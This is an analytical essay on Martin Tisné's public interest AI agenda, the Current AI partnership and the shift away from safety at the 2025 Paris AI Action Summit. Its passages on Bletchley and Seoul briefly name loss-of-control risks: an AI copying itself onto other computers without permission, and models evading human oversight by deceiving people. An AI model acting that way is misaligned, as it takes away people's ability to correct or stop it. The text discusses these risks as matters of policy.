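# Martin Tisné, public interest AI and the place of safety at the 2025 Paris summit

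## Tisné's role and the road from Bletchley to Paris

Martin Tisné is a philanthropy executive who served as France's envoy for public interest AI at the AI Action Summit, a meeting of governments, companies and civil society that France and India co-chaired in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Public interest AI means AI whose data, models and tools are built and governed to serve society at large. The summit was the third in a series, after Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, where governments mainly discussed whether the most capable AI models could cause very large-scale harm, and Seoul in May 2024. France widened the agenda, and some people who work on AI safety feared that the largest dangers would be neglected.

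Tisné held one of five portfolios. Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy, led preparations for the whole summit. Her views and Macron's overlap with Tisné's but are not the same.

### From open government to AI

Tisné came to AI from campaigns for government transparency. According to the Open Government Partnership's *Martin Tisné*, he helped set up that organisation in 2010 and 2011, then held a civil society seat on its steering committee until 2016. Its members, governments and civil society groups, agree on commitments to openness, and it grew to more than 70 countries. The Paris Peace Forum's *Martin Tisné* goes further, crediting him with founding the partnership alongside the Obama White House. He also initiated the International Open Data Charter and co-founded Publish What You Fund, which campaigns for transparency in foreign aid, and Integrity Watch Afghanistan,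 an anti-corruption group. Biographies like these tend to flatter, but they clearly show a pattern of building coalitions of governments, donors and civil society, often to promote open public data.

Tisné came to AI through his work on data. He was director of policy at the Omidyar Network, the philanthropy of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, and later a managing director at Luminate, a related funder, where he ran the work on data and digital rights. In a television interview, Luminate's *Martin Tisné discusses recently launched Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund*, he presented a fund for research on AI "for the public interest", so the phrase was in use around him well before the Paris summit. According to geopolitique.eu, he became chief executive of the AI Collaborative in November 2023. This initiative of The Omidyar Group aims to help regulate AI on democratic principles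 and give the public a voice in that regulation.

Tisné kept the job while he served as envoy. Fortune's *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* (2025) reported that the AI Collaborative was also an initial backer of Current AI, the partnership for public interest AI that he launched at the summit. He therefore spoke for the French state on public interest AI while running one of the organisations that paid for its main project, and he went on to chair the project's board.

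Tisné's former employer, the Omidyar Network, did not treat present and future dangers as competing concerns. In its *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest* (2023), published the day the Bletchley summit opened, senior vice president Michele Lawrence Jawando wrote of steering AI away from "both current and extreme harms". Her words are only weak evidence of what Tisné himself thought.

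### Bletchley Park

Four terms are central to the dispute over the summits. *Catastrophic risk* is the risk of harm on a very large scale, for instance from an AI model that helps a terrorist group make a biological weapon. *Existential risk* is the part of catastrophic risk that threatens human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The clearest example would be an engineered pandemic that nobody survived. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, perhaps because it has copied itself onto other computers without permission. It might lead to catastrophe or only to a week of disruption at one company, so the term is not a synonym for extinction. *Present-day harms* are harms that AI already causes or worsens, such as a hiring program that discriminates against women.

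The British government began to focus on catastrophic AI risk fairly late. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, recall that in 2018 a House of Lords committee still considered AI's real risks "far more mundane" than superintelligent machines. Ministers preferred light regulation. The government responded to ChatGPT's release in late 2022 by creating the AI Safety Institute, a public body to study and test advanced models, and holding the AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023.

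Twenty-eight countries, including the United States, China and France, agreed on a joint text with the European Union at Bletchley. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) focuses on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time, and warns of potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". Deliberate harm would come from people misusing the models, and unintentional harm from problems of control, where a system does something other than what humans intended. The signatories were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The words "existential" and "extinction" do not appear in the text, though later writers tend to overlook this. For example, Hugo Neuillé's *From Safety To Action* (2025) lists existential risk among the declaration's subjects.

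The summit also had practical results, which are set out in the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, the first of its kind. Governments and companies agreed on a plan for testing new models before release. The UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to lead an international report on the state of the science.

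Participants also asked for present-day harms such as bias, false information and inequality to be treated as urgently as the dangers of frontier AI, and many wanted work on both at once. They left the more ambitious safety proposals for the coming summits in South Korea and France. Some wanted to turn voluntary promises into law. Others suggested that governments might presume a model dangerous until someone proved it safe, or that AI in critical infrastructure should have a fail-proof off-switch.

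### Seoul

The UK and South Korea co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Its title no longer included the word "safety". In the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), which reproduces the summit's texts, leaders of ten countries and the European Union called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals". A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a longer statement with a section on each goal. They promised to make AI resources more accessible to small firms and universities, asked developers to consider their energy use, and promised to help developing countries build AI capabilities. They also wanted AI to reflect more languages and cultures. Much of the later Paris programme is recognisable in this statement, and the leaders were already calling the next meeting the "AI Action Summit".

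The most specific promises were still about safety. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that they included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu. Leading developers that had not yet published a framework for measuring the risks of their frontier models were to do so before the French summit. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, technology secretary Michelle Donelan said the companies' task was to set risk thresholds "beyond which they won't release their models".

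The ministers also set out to determine when a model's capabilities would pose a severe risk without safeguards. For example, a model might give real help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight by deceiving people or by copying and adapting itself without approval. The ministers hoped to have proposals ready for discussion before the Paris summit.

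*AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, a Tech Policy Press opinion piece that welcomed the later change of course, says Seoul kept to safety "to the exclusion of almost all other AI concerns". The declarations contradict this, though it is a fair enough description of what the sixteen companies signed. The shift towards innovation and inclusion began in the wording of the Seoul declarations, and France then rebuilt the event around it.

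### Why France dropped "safety"

In March 2024, two months before the Seoul summit, the French Artificial Intelligence Commission, a government-appointed body that Bouverot co-chaired, delivered its report on AI policy to Macron. The report, *AI* (2024), rejected what it called horror scenarios, stating that "today's AI systems will not lead to the end of humanity". The commission reasoned that no AI could yet surpass human intelligence in all tasks, let alone threaten humanity as a whole. It called such prospects "still hypothetical" and said they could not be the "alpha and omega" of the country's approach.

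They were more worried about concentration of power, with a few companies or states controlling AI and the data and computing it needs. They saw no evidence that generative AI made biological weapons easier to produce than an online search did. They based this judgement about the models of the time on a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND.

The commission still wrote that the hypothetical dangers "call for vigilance", and it wanted France to be able to evaluate the most advanced systems so that it could anticipate new risks. Its dispute with Bletchley was narrower than the rhetoric suggests. The Bletchley signatories worried about what frontier models might become able to do, while the commission mostly described what existing models could do, so they could both be right. They disagreed over how much policy should rest on a danger that had not yet appeared. The commission preferred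 to spend money elsewhere, including €500 million a year on an international fund for public interest AI, similar to the later Current AI.

Bouverot explained the new name in July 2024 on the podcast of the Washington AI Network (2024). She said that safety "has a tendency to focus on the risks", which stops people from being "on the front foot". "Action" was added because, after two summits, governments had to show that they were "not just meeting to meet". She did not want further voluntary commitments from companies. The organisers would take stock of the existing ones, and she hoped to move towards technical standards and public reporting of how companies measured up to them.

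The main deliverable would be public interest AI. She wanted countries in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia to get computing power, data and training. She doubted that talk of frontier models meant much to ordinary citizens, who would care more about cancer detection or schools.

Her case for "action" is not an argument against safety, because governments could have acted on the risk thresholds they had just promised in Seoul. Only her other argument, that attention to risk holds people back, explains why the word "safety" was dropped.

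Hadrien Pouget (2024) offered a more political explanation in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published five days after the podcast's date. France, he argued, wanted to replace the American and British emphasis on security with one on openness and innovation. Its government suspected that talk of frontier risks was a pretext for rules that would entrench the dominant American companies. A US order required American computing providers to report when foreigners trained powerful models, and the French commission had seen this as an attempt to slow down foreign competitors. Macron had long wanted a European "third way" between the United States and China, and France had a company to protect in Mistral, which had built its strategy around open models.

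Pouget thought the message could appeal to many countries, since plenty of them feared missing out on AI more than they feared AI. But he set France a demanding test:

- It would have to convince others that it had genuine concerns and was not simply shielding its own would-be champions.
- It would have to show why other countries should resist the security-first approach, which they might otherwise accept as the price of access to the technology.
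- It would need a positive plan for dealing with risk. Denial would not do, because public and expert opinion both favoured caution and the EU's own AI Act was set to regulate misuse and loss of control.

For the last of these, Pouget suggested building on the broader risks the commission had raised, such as concentration of power, disruption of work and the erasure of languages. France would still have to show that open innovation dealt with these risks better than security rules did.

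### Five tracks, five envoys

Five groups divided the work, meeting from the summer of 2024 and involving more than 700 participants. The French government's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* names an envoy for each group.

| Track | Envoy | Main concerns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public interest AI | Martin Tisné | Shared data, open models, citizen participation |
| Future of work | Sana de Courcelles | Effects on jobs, training, talks between employers and workers |
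| Innovation and culture | Roxanne Varza | Wider use of AI, infrastructure, copyright, sustainability |
| Trust in AI | Guillaume Poupard | Safety and security, malicious use, manipulation of information, discrimination |
| Global governance | Henri Verdier | Coordination of existing initiatives, entry of excluded countries |

Safety had been the subject of the whole Bletchley meeting, but in Paris it was part of one track, shared with disinformation and discrimination. The organisers presented this as continuity, which was partly true. They wrote that Poupard's group followed on from Bletchley and Seoul, and they promised open technical tools and common standards for safety. They also placed safety in an order of priority, as central to trust, which was itself a prerequisite for the "overarching aim" of public interest AI.

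The change affected scope as well as rank. The French government's description of the trust track mentioned cyber security and serious risks from malicious use, but not systems that evade human oversight, which ministers, including France's, had named as a severe risk nine months earlier. A reader concerned mainly about loss of control could find little in the programme that addressed it. However, as Neuillé noted, France announced INESIA, its counterpart to the safety institutes, a week before the summit.

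The strongest argument for the new format was wider participation. The French government counted seven countries that belonged to all the major international AI initiatives and 119 that belonged to none. India's role as co-chair and Tisné's track were both responses to this. His group of more than 200 people was to prepare a global platform for AI resources that any state or organisation could reuse. As planned, the platform came closer than anything else in the programme to passing Pouget's first test, because its benefits would not go mainly to French companies.

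In a short statement in the press kit, Tisné wrote that the choices AI models shape can affect whether women find work or whether researchers discover treatments for incurable diseases, and that such choices are collective. He concluded that "society must remain in control", referring to who decides what AI is for. A safety researcher could use the same words about a machine that nobody can switch off.

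## What Tisné means by public interest AI

Tisné made his case for public interest AI in pieces, through the summit's press kit, interviews and his own posts. Put together, it has four steps:

1. The effects of AI depend on collective choices, so society must stay in control.
2. On its present course, AI widens inequality, concentrates power and leaves important problems unsolved.
3. Shared data, open models and public participation would change that course.
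4. Governments, philanthropies and companies can pay for these together.

### The argument

Tisné's argument begins with his point in the press kit that choices about AI belong to society as a whole. Shortly after the summit, he called the future of AI "something we build together" on Bluesky. Few people would object, but the claim has little force without his second point, that a small group is in fact choosing for everyone else.

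The French government set out three problems under his track. A gap is growing between those who control AI and those who use it. A few private companies make most of the progress, which threatens the variety of developers and the sovereignty of countries with no leverage over the technology. Societies also miss chances to solve problems such as cancer, because data are scarce and public interest projects work in isolation.

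Inequality and concentration are problems of power and missed cures are a problem of waste, so a remedy for one may do nothing for the other. A public cancer dataset could help doctors everywhere and leave the AI market unchanged, since Google could train on it too. The organisers did allow for "controlled access" to some resources, so a data holder could in principle set conditions on who uses them.

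Tisné told Fortune that data, rather than computing power, was the bottleneck for public goods in AI. Much of the data a model would need to help cure cancer or analyse government policy is not on the internet. Governments often hold it but make it hard to access, and they could sometimes create datasets that no company could. He wanted Current AI to fund such datasets, with privacy protections, and small models for particular tasks, which use less energy and are easier to check for discrimination. Open-source tools would keep control of the technology from being concentrated, though he said the market "could go either way".

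Tisné argues for joint funding on the grounds that most countries have the same interest. He told Fortune that countries other than the United States and China are "more in the same boat" than they think. Macron's reasons were more national. In Current AI's launch press release, *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025), he promised partners computing power as well as data, and said the project would help develop "our own AI ecosystems in France and Europe".

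### Social media in 2010

As the summit opened, Tisné asked on Bluesky what people would have done differently in 2010 if they had known how social media would affect democracy and society. The comparison is about timing, since it is easier to shape a technology before a few companies dominate it. In the launch release he spoke of a "critical window" and "the harms of unchecked tech development". Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier make the same comparison in Lawfare, and also think that societies made bad choices about social media.

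The comparison is a better argument for acting early than for Tisné's particular remedy. In 2010, four students started Diaspora, an open alternative to Facebook, but few people moved to it because their friends were on Facebook. A person can switch chatbots without persuading anyone else to, so a public alternative in AI has better odds than Diaspora had. But that also means there may be more time to build one than Tisné suggests.

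### The non-aligned stack

A year later Tisné recast the argument in terms of sovereignty in *Towards An Open, Resilient, Non Aligned AI* (2026), an essay for the Groupe d'études géopolitiques that first appeared in the journal Le Grand Continent. The English version came out on 16 February 2026 for the AI Impact Summit in Delhi, the next summit in the series.

Tisné divides AI into a "stack" of four layers: infrastructure (chips and the cloud services that run on them), models, data and applications. Only the United States and China can hope to control all four. He argues that other countries should not want to, because a national version of everything would be too expensive. For him, sovereignty means resilience rather than ownership. A ministry that runs its services on one company's closed model is vulnerable because the company can change the terms. If the ministry uses an open model,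 which anyone may use, study, modify and share, it can switch hosts or modify the model.

Each government would then sort the parts of the stack into three groups. It would own the parts that it must own and realistically can. It would keep relying on foreign suppliers where the risk of doing so is smaller than the cost of replacing them. The rest should be open source and shared among what Tisné calls middle powers, a group that runs from France and Germany to Nigeria, India and Morocco. The title refers to the Non-Aligned Movement of countries that stayed out of both Cold War blocs, not to "alignment" as AI safety researchers use the word.

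The essay also explains more fully why data matters. Tisné writes that the performance of graphics chips for their price has doubled about every two years over the past decade, while ways of sharing data that people trust have "largely plateaued". To look for a cure for breast cancer, for example, researchers would need to train models on patients' treatment outcomes and probably on their genes. Patients would share this data only if they trusted that it would not lead to a higher insurance premium, a refused mortgage or trouble at work. Data trusts, which manage data on behalf of the people it describes, are one possible solution, but few if any have reached a useful size.

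Public participation was part of Tisné's remedy in 2025, but in his 2026 essay states are the main actors and the public appears mostly as users who want choice and privacy. He also now argues that AI models are becoming commodities. In his view, one company's model is about as good as another's for most public uses, and the value lies in the products people build on top.

This helps his case for open models, which need only be good enough, but it is hard to reconcile with his alarm about concentration, because sellers of interchangeable goods have little power over their buyers. He could answer that the power lies in chips and cloud services, but that would make computing a bottleneck, and he calls the preoccupation with computing an "obsession".

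### Current AI's money and record

Current AI gives grants and builds things itself, working on data, openness (shared standards and tools) and accountability (transparency, audits and public engagement). At the launch it named seven core partners: the French government, Google, Salesforce, Tisné's own AI Collaborative, and the Ford, MacArthur and Patrick J. McGovern foundations. It announced the $400 million only as a total, but France's share was €100 million, roughly a quarter, according to The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind*, from July 2026. Eight other countries, including Chile, Germany, Kenya and Nigeria, promised support, which may not include money. None of them is a core partner.

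The MacArthur Foundation said the target was $2.5 billion over five years, or $500 million a year, close to what the French commission had proposed for such a fund in 2024. Seventeen months after the launch, The Next Web still put commitments at "$400m" or more, about the same as at the launch.

The organisation was slow to start. It announced an interim committee in May 2025 and was looking for its first chief executive in July, as Tisné said on Bluesky. It appointed Ayah Bdeir, who had run AI strategy at Mozilla and founded the educational hardware company littleBits.

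Current AI made its first grants in June 2026, giving $3.2 million to four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon. The money pays for datasets in more than 50 African languages, offline tools that keep Indigenous communities' data inside their territory, and tools for auditing AI systems. The grants total less than one per cent of the $400 million. Bdeir responded, The Next Web reported, that "scale is not always the measure". She has a point about small languages, where a modest grant can achieve a lot. Her answer is less convincing from an organisation that wants to give the world a "public option" for AI, a free alternative to the commercial models.

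Its most ambitious product is Alpha Chat, an experimental open-source chatbot from July 2026. Ten organisations, including Hugging Face, Mozilla and the MIT Media Lab, built it in seven weeks. It runs on Apertus, a Swiss model whose training data and methods are open, as well as the model itself. EPFL, a technical university that helped make Apertus, describes the chatbot in *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot*. Alpha Chat does not present itself as a person or try to keep people talking. Users can see how much time and energy they have used and which tools the software is running, and they can delete all their data with one click.

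Alpha Chat is the start of a twelve-month project to build a complete product from open components. It supports Tisné's claim that openness lets organisations build on each other's work, but it fits less well with his view that data matter more than computing. Switzerland's national supercomputing centre helped to develop Apertus, and the Swiss AI Initiative behind the model allocated 8.5 million hours of graphics-chip time in one round of research support, according to EPFL. Kenya or Nigeria could not easily provide computing on that scale.

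### From problem to product in 22 Indian languages

Suno Sutra is a pocket-sized device that Current AI built with Bhashini, the Indian government's language technology programme. It illustrates Tisné's whole argument.

The Next Web illustrates the problem with a farmer in rural India who wants to look up a dying plant and speaks no English. According to India's Press Information Bureau, software may not recognize the language or accent of someone like her, may have confusing screens, and may require her to read and type. Translating an English chatbot removes only the language barrier.

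Voice assistants need recordings of natural speech, and companies have less reason to collect these for a small language than for English. Bhashini paid for AI4Bharat's *IndicVoices* (2025), a collection of 7,348 hours of spontaneous speech from 16,237 people in 145 districts and 22 languages, an average of about 330 hours per language. This is the sort of dataset Tisné has in mind, one that is expensive to make, useful to many developers, and natural for a state to fund.

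With such recordings, developers can train software that turns the farmer's question into text. A language model then writes an answer, and a text-to-speech program reads it aloud in her language. Suno Sutra runs AI in 22 Indian languages without an internet connection, so her voice need not leave the device. (Suno Sutra and IndicVoices share a sponsor and a number of languages, but that does not show that one was built from the other.)

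Bhashini and Current AI unveiled the device at the India summit in February 2026 and made it open source. Asianet Newsable reported that an innovation challenge then invited others to build on it. The device is therefore a reference design, a working example for others to adapt. Whether farmers benefit will depend on who takes it up, what they charge and how well it handles village accents. Bhashini was also supplying speech and translation services to Indian public platforms on its own, so it is hard to say how much Current AI added.

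### Whose public interest?

In the week before the Paris summit, Tisné discussed his hopes for it on Alix Dunn's podcast, Computer Says Maybe. The same episode featured Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist who runs the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin. After the summit, Birhane returned to the podcast for a live show on what people had meant by "public interest AI", a phrase the participants had heard repeatedly. Birhane asks what "public interest" and "AI" each mean.

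"AI" covers both a program that reads breast scans and a chatbot like Alpha Chat. A group of hospitals might train the scan reader with a good dataset and modest computing power, so Tisné's claims about data and small models suit it well, but they suit a general chatbot much less. "Public interest" is an even looser term, since any company with a health product can claim it. Brandusescu and Sieber (2025) wrote in *The Paris AI Summit*, subtitled "Deregulation, Fear, and Surveillance", that the event "was marketed as public interest AI".

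Tisné partly answered this in July 2025, when he wrote on Bluesky that AI governance "starts with the outcomes that matter to people". On this view, a project counts as public interest AI because of results that can be checked, such as whether a speech program understands rural speakers, though someone still has to choose the outcomes.

The better reply is that the affected communities should choose them, and Bdeir has argued this more fully than Tisné. She objects to developers training models on missionaries' Bible translations before Indigenous communities had agreed to anything, and she wants Current AI to build with communities and keep their data local. She also admits that none of her grantees has fully worked out who owns the data.

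### Market power and company money

The AI Now Institute, an American research group that studies the power of technology companies, thinks the plan fails unless governments confront market power. If Current AI pays for an open dataset, the largest companies can download it too, so public money might even make their data cheaper. An open model still needs chips, and many people will still use AI through search engines, phones and office software that a few companies own.

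Tisné's best answer is in his essay, where he urges states to embrace their "market-shaping role" and points to open banking in Britain. It is a good example, but it supports AI Now at least as much as it supports him. British banks opened up because the competition authority ordered the nine largest to let customers share their account data with other firms, not because a foundation gave grants to their rivals. Current AI has no power to give such orders. Regulators could force the market open while Current AI funds the organisations that are ready to enter it. Tisné's essay leaves room for that combination, but he proposes no specific measure against any dominant company.

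Taking Google's money is also an odd way to fight concentration. Google and Salesforce are core partners, and Fidji Simo, then a member of OpenAI's board, signed the open letter supporting Current AI. Bdeir defends the funding by saying "they're not investors, they're funders", meaning that they expect no financial return. That addresses profit but not influence, since an organisation may avoid annoying a funder without being asked to.

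Bdeir accuses large technology companies of building multilingual models "to expand their market, regardless of consent or context". Google has an interest in the languages Current AI wants to help. Its charitable arm, Google.org, supports a call for datasets in 50 African languages, as HapaKenya's *Masakhane Hub launches landmark funding initiative to scale AI* (2026) reported. It also helped to launch a programme with Microsoft and the Gates Foundation that selected 26 African-language projects. Some of Current AI's early supporters have become its collaborators. Hugging Face contributed to Alpha Chat, and Japan's Sakana AI has agreed to build an open stack with Current AI for Japanese and for neglected communities elsewhere.

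A stronger defence than Bdeir's is that the French state and several foundations also fund the project, so no single company should be able to end it by withdrawing. Tisné argues in the essay that large companies pay for the open-source software they use most and leave the less visible components beneath it to volunteers. A common fund could pay for those components, provided the companies do not decide where the money goes. One good test of that would be whether anybody uses Current AI's audit tools on a Google product.

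### Open models

Yoshua Bengio, who led the international scientific report commissioned at Bletchley, warned in Paris that people can misuse open models. A closed model runs on its developer's computers, so the developer can watch for abuse and close accounts. The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers that encode what the model learned in training. Anyone can then run a private copy and train it to stop refusing harmful requests, and the developer cannot recall it. This lack of control is also what makes openness attractive to Tisné, because no supplier can cut off a hospital in Nairobi that runs its own copy.

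The best reply is that the danger depends on what the model can do. A small model that reads breast scans or transcribes Hausa is of almost no use to a criminal, and one more modest chatbot adds little to what people can already download. Tisné makes part of this argument. He favours small models, which Fortune described as easier to deploy safely, though it was referring to bias and discrimination. In the essay he also praises ROOST, a non-profit that makes open safety tools. Defenders of open models often argue that a new model adds little to what people can already download, but he does not make that argument there.

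The reply works for the datasets, language tools and chatbot that Current AI had funded or built by July 2026, but not for Tisné's general principle that the more open the stack is, the more resilient it is. He sets no limit on how capable an open model may be, and an open model that is very good at finding software flaws helps a government's attackers even as it frees the government from foreign suppliers. Tisné could make an exception for the most capable models without giving up much, since by his own account most public interest projects do not need them.

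## What inclusion and action amounted to in Paris

France justified the new format with the words "inclusion" and "action". People can be included by attending, by having a say in the outcome, or by benefiting from it. The Paris summit did best at getting people to attend.

### Who came and who signed

According to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the British capped the Bletchley Park summit at 100 people from 30 countries, while Paris drew more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries. France also consulted widely beforehand. Besides the 700 or more people in the five working groups, the French government counted over 500 organisations at its civil society meetings and several thousand contributions to a public consultation. A steering committee from about 40 countries and international institutions met five times.

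The number of signatories also grew. Twenty-eight countries had signed at Bletchley. The Paris list published by the Prime Minister of Canada has 58 countries, plus the EU and the African Union Commission. Press reports gave a total of 61.

Of the 36 states that signed in Paris but not at Bletchley, 21 were EU members. All 27 EU members signed in Paris, compared with six at Bletchley, while the number of African signatories rose from three to seven. France had wanted to bring in the 119 countries outside all the major AI initiatives, and EU members were generally not among them.

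### Who had a say

In DFRLab's *At the AI Action Summit, bragging rights for hosts* (2025), Konstantinos Komaitis was scathing about the summit's lack of openness. He wrote that civil society groups struggled to get tickets, and that governments did not deal directly with anyone else on the first day and met behind closed doors on the second. He added that only governments had input into the final statement.

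The dates of the drafts support him, and anyone who travelled to Paris hoping to change the text was probably too late. Transformer's *Leaked* published a full draft dated 30 January, eleven days before the summit opened. In a draft from the Council of the EU, the passages on public interest AI and energy were already close to the final version.

The working groups may have had more influence, because the declaration's main projects, on public interest AI, energy and jobs, match what the groups had been preparing for months. It seems that outsiders helped shape the projects but governments alone decided the wording.

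Participants also had a chance to voice criticism. Linda Griffin of Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, told Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* that the fringe events allowed "freer conversations" about the power of a few companies. She had not come across another big AI gathering where people could be so critical. This openness had some value, but it did not give participants a say in the outcome.

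### The Paris declaration

The summit's closing text was the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. It lists six priorities, few of which come with a specific measure.

| Priority | What the signatories announced or promised |
| --- | --- |
| Wider access to AI | A platform and incubator for public interest AI, which became Current AI |
| AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy | More work on transparency and on risks to the integrity of information |
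| Innovation without market concentration | No specific measure |
| A good effect on jobs | A network of observatories to study AI's effects on work |
| Sustainable AI | An observatory on AI's energy use, with the International Energy Agency |
| International cooperation | Renewed support for a UN dialogue and scientific panel on AI |

On safety, the signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "noted" the voluntary commitments made there. They did not mention frontier AI, biological weapons, loss of control, or the international scientific report that Bengio's team had published about a week before.

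The summit did only somewhat better on present-day harms. Jobs and energy got observatories, which can measure problems but not fix them. The text mentions disinformation in part of a sentence, and it refers to human rights and gender equality but not to discrimination by AI systems. *'Devoid of any meaning'*, a Euronews report (Davies, 2025), quotes Jessica Galissaire of Renaissance Numérique, a French think tank, as saying that on fundamental rights the signatories "just committed to talking more".

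### Vance's speech and the two refusals

The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign. Vice President J.D. Vance spoke on the second day, and Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025) has the transcript. He had not come to talk about AI safety, he said, but about "AI opportunity". He made four main points:

- American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", and the United States would be the partner of choice for other countries.
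- Excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.
- AI must stay free of ideological bias, and American AI must not become a tool of censorship.
- AI would make workers more productive and would never replace them.

Vance criticised the EU's Digital Services Act for policing "so-called misinformation" and the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, for its costs to small firms. He also warned against cheap technology from authoritarian states, saying that buying it meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master" (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*).

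Some of Vance's views were close to French thinking. He said that restricting AI now would unfairly benefit established companies, and French officials had suspected frontier safety rules of doing the same. He also liked the "deregulatory flavor" of the conference. But he wanted the most powerful systems built in America with American chips, while Tisné's project was meant to free other countries from dependence on American technology.

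The American government gave no precise reason for refusing to sign the declaration. The Times's *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration* reported that Washington had pushed to remove the words "inclusive and sustainable". RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* cites the Times as also reporting that the Americans did not want the declaration to mention existential risk, AI's environmental effects or the United Nations.

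If these press reports about private negotiations are right, the Americans got only one of those three omissions. The final text does not mention existential risk, but it discusses the environment and cites the UN repeatedly. Even that one omission is poor evidence of American influence, since the French commission had dismissed the end of humanity as a horror scenario a year earlier.

Explaining Britain's decision not to sign, the prime minister's spokesman said the government agreed with much of the declaration but thought it offered too little "practical clarity" on global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". The Times inferred that Britain had sided with Washington. It may have, but it signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity the same day, so it evidently did not share the reported American objection to sustainability.

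The British government's complaint about security is at least consistent with the text of the declaration. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, found it hard to identify anything in it that the government disagreed with.

### Money, institutions and duties

"Action" in Paris mostly meant investment. Macron announced €109 billion in pledges from private investors for AI in France over the coming years, largely for data centres. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced another €200 billion for Europe. Companies and investors had pledged €150 billion of this, and the Commission was to add €50 billion.

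The French figure alone is more than 250 times the $400 million behind Current AI. The two are not strictly comparable, because a data centre costs far more than a dataset and its investors expect a profit. But the difference matters for who benefits, because most of the money announced in Paris was for building AI in Europe, and countries outside the major AI initiatives could hope mainly for a share of the $400 million.

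Macron promoted France to investors on the strength of its electricity supply. Playing on Donald Trump's slogan "drill, baby, drill", he said that in France it was "plug, baby, plug". His case was reasonable, since according to his government's press kit 93 per cent of the country's electricity in 2023 came from low-carbon sources, and France exported a large surplus the following year. Yet the press kit also described AI's energy use as "untenable" and cited a forecast that it would be ten times higher in 2026 than in 2023. Moving data centres to France gives them cleaner electricity without reducing the amount the models use.

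The summit addressed AI's environmental effects through the Coalition for Sustainable AI, which brings together governments, companies and others. Its members took on no enforceable obligations. In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, Müller and Spielkamp called this kind of initiative "window-dressing". They run AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns against harm from automated systems and stayed out of the coalition.

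Companies left Paris with no new legal duties. The organisers had promised at least to take stock of the safety commitments from Seoul. Many of the companies had complied, according to CSIS, but none presented its safety framework at the summit, and they showed off products instead.

If anything, European leaders were moving towards less regulation. Von der Leyen promised to cut red tape. Macron agreed, but said some regulation was necessary because people would reject AI they could not trust. Soon afterwards, the Commission dropped a proposed AI liability directive meant to help people seek redress when AI systems violated their rights. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, told Computer Weekly that she often asks people to list the laws that stand in the way of progress, and that in many areas there are none.

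### Critics who shared Tisné's concerns

Some of the summit's harshest critics had no wish to return to Bletchley's agenda. Müller and Spielkamp wanted AI that solves particular problems within environmental limits, and they wanted governments to confront concentration of power. This is close to Tisné's programme, and they welcomed Current AI as an encouraging sign. But they thought the summit as a whole had copied the American belief in bigger models and lighter rules, and that the chance to offer an alternative "has not been seized".

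EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups that had staff at the summit, regretted that the organisers had put business needs above the public interest. It also accused the French government of ignoring the harm AI already does to people and the environment. The charge is awkward for France because attention to such harms was one of the main arguments for widening the agenda.

In January 2025, von Thun and Nie of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, predicted in *The Paris AI Action Summit* that the summit would fail to align AI with the public interest unless it tackled the dominance of the largest technology companies. They pointed out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft control two-thirds of the cloud computing market. The summit failed by that test, because the signatories named market concentration as something to avoid but did nothing specific about it.

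The Oxford academics Tasioulas, Cofone and Green reached a similar conclusion. They welcomed France's move away from what they called "AI safety" rhetoric but still called the summit a missed opportunity.

Others saw the change of subject as the achievement. An analysis on eTrade for all called the summit a success that brought clarity to the global debate. Mike Bracken, who belonged to Macron's Global Tech Thinkers group and so was not a neutral observer, made the fullest case in Public Digital's *Reframing the AI debate*. He argued that Paris had begun to recast AI as a public asset after years of talk about existential threats and the singularity, a hypothetical point at which machines surpass human intelligence. He considered new institutions such as Current AI the most far-reaching outcome, because countries need somewhere to share data and learn from one another.

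He told Computer Weekly that the events that matter are those that result in "institutions, money, change and delivery". Paris produced an institution and some money, but delivery was slow. Current AI made its first grants sixteen months later. Bracken also cared more about Britain's participation in Current AI than about whether it signed the summit declaration, but Britain was not among the governments that backed the project at launch.

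Bracken and AlgorithmWatch both liked Current AI, Tisné's project, but disagreed about how much it mattered. Bracken treated it as the beginning of something large, while AlgorithmWatch compared it with everything else announced that week. The figures better support AlgorithmWatch's view. Birhane and AI Now doubted the project itself, as well as its size.

### What Delhi kept

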